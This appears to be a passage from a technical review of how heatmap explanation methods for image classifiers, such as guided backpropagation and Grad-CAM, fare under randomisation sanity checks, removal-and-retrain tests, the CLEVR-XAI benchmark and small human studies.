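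Neither result depends on DeepDream explaining the network. Suzuki and colleagues' theory of hallucinations depends more on how the algorithm works. They compare DeepDream to a brain whose expectations overwhelm its visual input. In their comparison, low layers correspond to geometric hallucinations and high layers to hallucinations of objects. They describe the algorithm as reducing errors in categorisation, but the original version has no correct category as a target. They call the parallel with the brain functional, not computational.

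*Beyond the reducing valve*, a review of such simulations, values DeepDream because its patterns come from a network's training rather than from a human designer. In a later experiment, *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, 52 people watched original and DeepDream videos. After each set, they listed unusual uses for objects such as a newspaper, and identified the colour of words while ignoring their meaning. The study reports greater cognitive flexibility after the DeepDream videos. Because these were compared only with the unaltered videos, we can't tell whether the learned patterns mattered or whether any equally strange video would have had the same effect.

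## What happens to the maps when a network's weights or training labels are scrambled?

A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to test heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where "saliency maps" means heatmaps of every kind. They destroyed what a network had learned, then recomputed its heatmap for the same image. A heatmap that stays the same can't have been showing what the network learned, so it can't help someone find mistakes in the network.

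Such a heatmap may still reflect the network's architecture. A convolutional network responds to patterns in its input even when its weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map of these responses could be useful when knowing the architecture is enough.

### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

The parameter randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output layer and working down towards the image. Layers not yet reached keep their trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also tried randomising a single layer and leaving the others trained.

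The tests on ImageNet photographs used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and randomised its weights block by block in 17 stages. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

The data randomisation test keeps the training images but gives them random labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the smaller networks this way until they gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Random labels have no consistent relationship to the images, so a network can only memorise them, and its answers for new images are no better than guesses. The test then compares this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, which can reveal a heatmap that depends on the weights but not on any real connection between images and labels.

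The toy network shows how a guided picture can remain unchanged in the first stage of the parameter test. If class B's weights replace class A's in the last layer, A's saliency map changes from (3, 1) to (4, −2), but its guided picture is the same once scaled for display.

### How similar are two heatmaps?

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye and with three measures:

- **Spearman's rank correlation** puts the pixels of each map in order of their values and compares the two orders. They computed it both with the signs of the values and without them.
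- **The structural similarity index (SSIM)** compares the two maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, by their average values and by how their values vary together.
- **The histogram-of-gradients (HOG) correlation** describes each cell of 16 by 16 pixels by the directions of its edges and correlates the descriptions.

They used SSIM and the HOG correlation only for ImageNet, because these measures suit natural images. To find out how unrelated maps would score, they compared random noise with the saliency maps of 50 photographs. The average score on every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

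### Which maps changed

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights or labels were scrambled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes both methods as failing the weight and label tests.

Adebayo and colleagues trained the Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. When they replaced all of its weights with random ones, the guided backpropagation map of an X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the one made with the trained weights. A radiologist could easily take the sharply drawn bones in the map for the evidence behind the network's estimate, but they appear even when the weights are random and contain no information about age.

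Some other methods gave mixed results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how SmoothGrad's map of a bird changed a lot but became a noisy drawing of edges instead of pure noise. When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the bird's outline remained visible throughout. This is partly because the product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background, even a random gradient therefore gives a picture of the digit. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of such methods, counts only two that fully passed. For an image of the digit 0, most of the methods gave very similar maps whether the network had learned from correct or random labels.

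Guided Grad-CAM's failure comes from guided backpropagation. The method multiplies the guided picture by a Grad-CAM map, which is so coarse that it barely varies between neighbouring pixels, so all the fine detail comes from the guided picture. For example, suppose that four neighbouring pixels have guided values of 2, 5, 1 and 4, and that the Grad-CAM map is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The product is (2, 5, 0.5, 2). If scrambling the weights swaps the two Grad-CAM values but doesn't change the guided picture, the product becomes (1, 2.5, 1, 4). The second pair is now brighter than the first, but the ratios within the pairs are still 2 to 5 and 1 to 4. Similarly, a cat's stripes would have the same pattern in both versions, unless the Grad-CAM map was dark there.

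### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so scrambling a network's weights can't change its output. Adebayo and colleagues found the detector's output strikingly similar to the maps from some of the methods they tested. When they set everything in an image except its edges to zero, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as those for the full image.

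This similarity can mislead people because the edges in a photograph often belong to the object the network has classified. Someone who sees the outline of a bird, and knows the network classified the image as "bird", may take the outline as the reason for the classification. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias and conclude that looking at the pictures isn't enough to tell an explanation from ordinary image processing.

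"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions to explain how edges can appear in a map without training. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to active units. Where the image is uniform, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units switch on or off, so the gradient changes.

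A row of pixels is enough to show this. Let each unit compute twice its own pixel minus the pixel to its left, and let the row be

4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1,

continuing with the same values at both ends. Only the unit at the first 1 is off, because 2·1 − 4 = −2. The gradient is

1, 1, 2, −1, 1, 1,

which stands out only at the edge. Nobody trained this filter to find edges. But the plain gradient draws the edge here as well as guided backpropagation does, so the example doesn't explain why the two behave so differently in deep networks. Nie and colleagues' theory of how guided backpropagation partly redraws its input does that better.

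### A similarity measure that rewards noise

Whether a method passes the test depends partly on how the similarity between maps is measured. As the weights of Inception v3 were scrambled, the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation stayed among the most similar to the originals by SSIM, even though Grad-CAM is counted among the methods that passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* points out that in other cases a measure showed a clear difference between maps that looked very similar.

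The formula for SSIM suggests why. For matching windows A and B in the two maps, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give it as

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both windows are blank, every μ and σ is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible. The final ReLU in Grad-CAM can leave much of a map blank, so two of its maps may score well merely for being dark in the same places.

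Noise has the opposite effect and lowers SSIM. Suppose the two windows have equal means, variances of 0.04 and a C₂ of 0.001. If their patterns are similar, with a covariance of 0.03, SSIM is 0.061/0.081, or about 0.75. If one window contains unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM falls to 0.001/0.081, or about 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM, as long as the expected covariance isn't negative. Because the test counts low similarity as success, a method that ignored the network and drew new random specks each time would get an almost perfect score.

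The paper proves similar results for the rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between suitably scaled maps. If the two maps are unrelated and both average zero, this difference is 2. In its experiments on the first 1000 ImageNet validation images, the difference came close to 2 for saliency maps and integrated gradients, which may be a sign of noise in the gradients.

A saliency map can therefore change a lot in the randomisation test either because the network has changed or because the map is so noisy that almost any two versions would differ. Binder and colleagues point out that the test can't distinguish these causes. A lower similarity score is thus weak grounds for ranking the saliency map above guided backpropagation, though this doesn't show that guided pictures depend on what the network learned.

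How researchers prepare the maps can also change the result. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that integrated gradients fail the parameter test when the signs of the map's values are removed but pass when they are kept. They also object to dividing each map by its largest value, because one extreme pixel can then change the scale of the whole comparison, so they divide by the square root of the average squared value instead.

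### What remains when only the upper layers are random

Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its features when only the upper layers are random.

If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of the image, the higher layers can't respond to it. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, gave the remaining layers five different sets of random weights, and drew the maps with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. A lake's surface and some grass were dark in the maps both before and after randomisation. A map that highlighted them afterwards would have been less faithful.

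Skip connections also carry information past a randomised layer. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer and found that the 1000 class logits still correlated strongly with their original values. The relevance map barely changed, because most of the relevance came through the skip connection. A faithful explanation should also change little when the network's output is much the same as before.

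In any ReLU network, strong activations are also likely to remain influential. Suppose that one unit has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and that random weights connect both to a unit in the next layer. The weaker one can contribute as much only if its weight is at least ten times the other's. If the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker one matches it is

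1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 3%.

Binder and colleagues prove a theorem for groups of units with normally distributed weights, which implies that regions with strong activations tend to stay bright after the layers above are randomized. For some methods, including the gradient multiplied by the input, they also prove a link between larger contributions and larger values in the heatmap, but for guided backpropagation they rely on the maps they observed.

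By this argument, moderate similarity at the early stages of the test is a poor reason to reject a method. The argument applies less to the bone X-ray, where every weight was random, so no trained layer remained to preserve anything.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was better than the saliency map at predicting how the network's output changes when regions of the image are blurred. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that guided backpropagation's pictures contain nothing relevant. They accept that changing the network's weights, and with them its behaviour, should change its explanation. But they conclude that the randomisation test should only be used to check whether a heatmap responds to the scrambling at all, and that it can't rank two methods that both respond.

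### Is the task to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend guided backpropagation with a stronger argument that also applies when every weight is random. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network should use it, and an untrained network may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The two heatmaps could then look alike even if both are right. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the middle, and the bone X-rays may be a similar case.

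In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the effect of training on the heatmap for an image x as

Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S is the heatmap, Mₜ a network trained on task t, M′ an untrained network of the same design and Pr(t | x) the probability that the task is t given the image. If the test uses only ordinary tasks, this becomes the comparison that Adebayo and colleagues made. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which the untrained network should respond to the wrong things:

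- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, its guided picture differed clearly from that of an untrained network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The guided pictures highlighted whichever object the network had learned to identify.
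- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from one group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided picture highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while an untrained network's picture highlighted both photographs.

The saliency map also passed in all three cases. These results show that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges, since an edge detector would have outlined the baboon as clearly as the espresso. They also fit the earlier finding that training makes a picture's background fade, since the trained layers can stop passing on what the task doesn't require.

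This defence is limited because Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and made the photograph maps for the correct label only. They don't show whether the guided picture for "banana" would have left the espresso dark. Experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues suggest that it might look much the same as the picture for the correct label. Even with the new tasks, the guided picture of an ordinary photograph can't show what training added if it looks the same before and after training.

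The revised test is also easy to pass, since a clear difference on one task can be enough. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, and say it gives no reason to prefer the saliency map to guided backpropagation.

### Tests with less noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the parameter test in two ways. Their Smooth version adds random noise to 50 copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and averages the heatmaps before making the comparison. It also randomises the network starting from the layer nearest the image, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the picture.

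On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made saliency maps look considerably more similar before and after randomisation but barely changed the guided pictures. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap remained, so noise accounts for only part of it. A drawback of averaging is that the test no longer compares the noisy maps that a method's users see.

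Their Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, a number that is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is

(entropy after randomising all weights − entropy before) / entropy before.

For example, if 90% of a map's values fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The score is based on the reasoning that a random network's output is less certain, so its explanation should carry less information.

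By this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the saliency map and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original verdict. The new ranking doesn't show that guided pictures stop looking like the input when the network is random, because entropy ignores where the values are. Shuffling all the pixels of a map leaves its entropy unchanged, while giving a picture of a cat a wider range of greys would raise it. A saliency map may also gain little entropy because it is noisy to begin with.

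The revised tests are not very dependable either. Hedström and colleagues included a random heatmap as a control, which should always score lowest, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation scored slightly lower. No method was best on every network and image collection. They also graded the tests on whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones, with 1 as a perfect grade. One revised test graded higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by a small margin, and the highest grade was 0.74.

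Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were made random, so they count all the methods, including guided backpropagation, as passing if any change is enough. Adebayo and colleagues failed guided backpropagation because its maps changed so little that a person would draw the same conclusion from them, but nobody has established how much a map must change for a method to pass.

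### What passing proves

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. Passing is not sufficient, because a heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still give a wrong picture of what the network does with an image. A heatmap of random specks can also pass the test without depending on the network at all.

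Grad-CAM passed the original tests, yet it highlighted the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' altered VGG-16 could not use. Scrambling that network's weights would probably have changed the maps but would not have revealed this error.

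## How do the maps score when important regions are removed or known in advance?

Researchers use two kinds of test to check whether a heatmap marks the right part of an image, which the randomisation tests don't show. In removal tests, they remove the regions that the heatmap marks as important and measure how much worse the network does. In the other kind, they build images in which they already know where the relevant part is. Removal tests mostly favour Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation, but the best-known test of the second kind strongly favours guided backpropagation.

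### Covering one patch at a time

An occlusion map shows how far a class score falls when a grey square covers each patch of an image. It adapts Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test, using a class score instead of a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues judged other heatmaps by their rank correlation with occlusion maps on 2510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
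|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, but all of these correlations are weak. Suppose an image has five patches, numbered in order of how much covering each one lowers the score, with patch 1 lowering it most. A heatmap that ranks them 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 has a rank correlation of 0.3 with the true order, higher than that of any method in the table, even though it places the most important patch third.

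Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from where it locates the evidence rather than from its smoothness. Occlusion maps are coarse, which could unfairly favor Grad-CAM, but Guided Grad-CAM scored highest even though it is as finely detailed as guided backpropagation.

The occlusion map used as the reference may also be wrong. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear alone, covering one ear hardly changes the network's score for "dog", so the occlusion map shows both ears as unimportant. A heatmap that correctly marked the ears would then be rated lower for disagreeing with the occlusion map.

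### Deleting regions in order of importance

Deleting regions one after another, without restoring them, eventually removes both ears. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* turned this into a score. The researchers divided each image into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the blocks by a heatmap. Starting with the most important, they replaced each block with random colours and recorded the class score f. The heatmap's score is the average drop,

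AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)],

where x₀ is the original image, xₖ the image after k deletions, and k runs from 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the researchers averaged it over all images.

Suppose four regions contribute 4, 3, 1 and 0 to a class score of 8, and a test deletes three of them.

| Contributions, in order of deletion | Class score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Average drop |
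|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (best order) | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 4.75 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 8, 7, 3, 0 | 3.5 |
| Random order, on average | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 3 (worst order) | 8, 8, 7, 4 | 1.25 |

The study used 5040 images from each of three collections and deleted 100 blocks from each image, or 15.7% of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest, the deconvnet came second and the saliency map came last. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the saliency map did worse than deleting blocks in random order. The study did not include guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM.

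A deletion score also depends on the network, so a low score can result from a poor network rather than a poor heatmap. When the researchers repeated the test at different stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, the heatmap scores rose along with the network's accuracy.

A more serious problem is that photographs with blocks of random colour are unlike anything in the network's training data. The class score may fall because the deleted blocks contained evidence for the class, or just because of this mismatch.

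### Retraining after the deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this problem by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

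Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains the network after every deletion. They computed a heatmap for each training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Then they trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap. For comparison, they also deleted pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector.

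They also ran the reverse test, in which the new networks receive only the top-ranked pixels and higher accuracy is better. The next table shows the results for ImageNet and for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs on which the network reached 66.65% accuracy with intact images.

| Order of importance | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
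|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% | 38.12% | 37.24% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% | 44.33% | 44.81% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% | 56.08% | 57.51% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% | 59.76% | 62.59% |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged | 15.53% | 62.42% | 5.21% | 49.32% |

In the removal test, guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, except when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues report that it did worse at every level of deletion, but their figures show it doing slightly better than random at 10% on all three datasets. On ImageNet, for example, it lowered accuracy to 72.29%, compared with 72.65% for random removal.

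Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them gives the opposite result. On Birdsnap, the 10% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest gave an accuracy of 62.59%, close to the result for whole photographs and far above that for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues give this test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly. But the two results are compatible. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a set of pixels can be enough to identify a bird even if the bird can easily be identified without them.

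The scores also depend on how negative values are treated. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so strongly negative pixels counted as the least important and were removed last. In a guided picture, such pixels probably lie along edges too. Ranking by squared values instead improved guided backpropagation's result by about 8.4 percentage points when 90% of the pixels were removed, which made it slightly better than random.

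The method in the last row of the table squares the guided maps for 15 noisy copies of each image and averages them. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest destroyed nearly all the information. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the averaged maps tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they could not explain why averaging worked so well.

A limitation of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues demonstrate the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. The other twelve contain noise that also affects those four, so a model can use them to cancel that noise. Removing the twelve makes the original model perform worse, but a retrained model does equally well without them. This counts as a success for ROAR because it shows that the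 twelve features carry no information about the label. But a heatmap that highlighted them would be partly right about the original model.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later studies ran ROAR with it on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was one of three methods that clearly did better than the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it was among the best, while deleting the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from having smooth maps. To check, they smoothed the maps from their own method, which then scored about as well as Grad-CAM.

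### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A perfect heatmap marks the object, and deleting the marked area leaves a grey hole in the same place. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the perfect heatmap the worst possible score.

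Rong and colleagues separate the effects with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I(a; b) is the number of bits of information that a gives about b, and a bar means "for someone who already knows". The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if nobody can work out the mask from the altered image.

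In the example, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1 bit. The grey hole is visible, so the third term is 0. The total is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling made the hole invisible, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be for a perfect heatmap.

This leak may partly explain guided backpropagation's poor ROAR scores. Its maps are brightest along edges, so replacing the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour draws grey lines around the object. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that setting all the pixels along an edge to the average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

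Rong and colleagues' remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding some noise, which makes the gap hard to see. They found that with this filling, retraining no longer changed the results significantly, and skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also ranked methods more consistently between the two deletion orders, most important pixels first and least important first. It works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, because the interpolation relies on properties of image data.

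### A reward for blurry maps

Smooth maps keep their advantage even when the deleted region is disguised. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels that use no information about the network. One deletes pixels scattered at random, and the other deletes a random rectangle of the same total area. They tested both with ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

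| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle's 5.3% is about as low as the best result Hooker and colleagues got on their own bird photographs. The two studies used different collections, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the shape of the deleted area can improve a test score.

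Song and colleagues then blurred nine kinds of heatmap, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby, before deleting any pixels. This improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons and the ROAD score in 154 of 162. Neither change can add information about the network, because both use only the finished heatmap. But the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

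They also prove that a heatmap can score better while losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels and its label is the value of the first. An informative heatmap marks whichever pixel the network relies on. If that is the second pixel, deleting it leaves the label readable from the first. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score because deleting that pixel always removes the label, even though the heatmap contains no information about the network.

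Grad-CAM may therefore score well on ROAR either because its map marks what the network uses or just because removing the highlighted pixels deletes a large connected area from the middle of the object.

### Images with a known answer

Removal tests have to alter the image or the network. Arras and colleagues avoided this by building CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each of the 10,000 scenes contains 3 to 10 simple shapes of varying colour, size and material, placed at random on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. When the network answers correctly, a faithful heatmap should concentrate on those pixels.

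Arras and colleagues tested a network that had answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They used two measures:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls on the target. If 12 out of 20 units fall on the sphere, it is 0.6.
- **Rank accuracy** compares the target with an equal number of the brightest pixels. If the sphere covers 50 pixels and 30 of the 50 brightest pixels lie on it, it is also 0.6.

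The next table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column shows how much of the brightness fell on any object, relevant or not.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Rank accuracy, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
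| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM came last on both measures, with about two thirds of the brightness in its maps on the empty background. The methods ranked in much the same order on 100,000 more complex questions, such as those that compare several objects.

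Grad-CAM fails partly because its maps are coarse, so a bright cell easily extends past the edge of a small object. For large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, not far below the 0.63 of guided backpropagation.

Averaging the gradients probably harms the maps more here than in an ordinary classifier. This network combines the question with the feature maps only after the last convolution, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. Only the gradients depend on whether the question is about the sphere or the cube beside it, and Grad-CAM averages them over all positions. Arras and colleagues also attribute the poor result to this averaging, which dilutes the gradient.

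The table gives each method's best score among the variants that Arras and colleagues tried, including ten ways of combining the colour channels where a method needed it. The choice of variant can change the score a lot. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 when it started from a black image, as its inventors had suggested. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher with the guided rule at every ReLU than with the rule only in the convolutional layers.

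The test also assumes that the network used the target, but in principle it could determine an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the target area. Arras and colleagues checked this by looking separately at questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. Guided backpropagation's mass accuracy rose slightly to 0.64, while Grad-CAM's stayed at 0.09, so shadows don't explain the gap between the methods.

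### Do the tests agree?

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their results contradict those of both ROAR and the randomisation tests. They suspect that the networks and images in those tests differ too much from the ones people want explained. They may be right, but the tests also measure different things.

Guided backpropagation can succeed in CLEVR-XAI even though its pictures barely change with the class, because the question is one of the network's inputs. Asking about the cube instead of the sphere changes which ReLUs are on in the later layers, and guided backpropagation uses those on/off states to compute its picture. Arras and colleagues computed the maps only for the answer the network gave, so they did not test whether the guided picture for "metal" differs from the one for "rubber" when the question stays the same. A guided picture could therefore highlight the right object without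 showing why the network preferred one answer.

The removal tests favour Grad-CAM because deleting a large connected area removes more information than deleting thin lines, while the small targets in CLEVR-XAI favour finely detailed maps. The networks also differ, and a map that works on a ResNet50, where Grad-CAM is the same as CAM, can fail on a network that combines its feature maps in a more complicated way.

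Tests of the same kind can rank heatmap methods differently even when the network and images stay the same. Tomsett and colleagues compared deletion tests on one network trained on CIFAR-10. They tested four kinds of heatmap, including the saliency map but not guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, and used an edge detector as a control. When they deleted the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they used random colours instead, SHAP did best.

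The ranking reversed when the least important pixels were deleted first. The edge detector, which uses no information from the network, was now among the best. It gives its lowest values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these removes little that the network relies on.

Tomsett and colleagues also tried a measure that deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting changes with the heatmap. Across images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0 to 0.34 with the scores from deleting the most important pixels first, which is much too low for two measures of the same property.

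The results also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each test ranked the methods from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it is random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The method with the best average over 10,000 images can therefore still give worse maps than other methods for many of them.

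Tomsett and colleagues stress that these figures apply to one network and one image dataset. They advise developers of heatmap methods to use several measures and to investigate why the measures disagree, using a variety of networks and data.

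## Do the maps help people find out what a model has learned?

To teach a person something useful, a heatmap has to help them notice a fault in the network or judge when to trust it. Automatic scores don't measure whether it does. The Grad-CAM paper describes one case in which a map seems to have exposed a fault, and reports two experiments with people.

### A classifier of doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but classified only 82% of the test images correctly. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

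The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, kept the size of each class the same and retrained the network. The retrained network then reached 90% accuracy on what they call a more balanced test set. In their examples, the new maps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

With these proportions, the first network could have done well on the search engine's pictures by using gender alone. Calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would correctly label 78% of those doctors and 93% of those nurses, or 85.5% overall if the classes are the same size. If each class had equal numbers of men and women, the same rule would be right only half the time.

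The maps showed where the evidence was in each picture, but the researchers had to work out what it meant. A highlighted face could also mean that the network used age or glasses. The count of men and women made gender the likely explanation, and the improvement after rebalancing supports it. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether both accuracies come from the same test images. It also doesn't show that the maps were needed, because the misclassified women or a count of the training pictures could have revealed the problem, and nobody tested whether people would have found it without a heatmap.

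Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to check individual answers. One network answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person in a photograph was hitting. They concluded from its map that it had produced the answer from the context without using the ball, and they warned that such a network might be risky in practice. But Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse that it can miss a small object, so a dark patch over the ball is weak evidence that the network did not use it.

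### Two experiments with online workers

In the first experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes and made a separate picture for each class. They asked 43 workers which of the two classes each picture depicted. Guessing would be right half the time.

The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. The paper reports this as a gain of 16.79 percentage points, but 61.23% is only about 11 points above the 50% expected from guessing. With the deconvnet, the workers were right in 53.33% of cases, or 61.23% when it was multiplied by Grad-CAM. The paper calls Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four methods even though these figures show a tie, so one of the two 61.23% scores may be a misprint.

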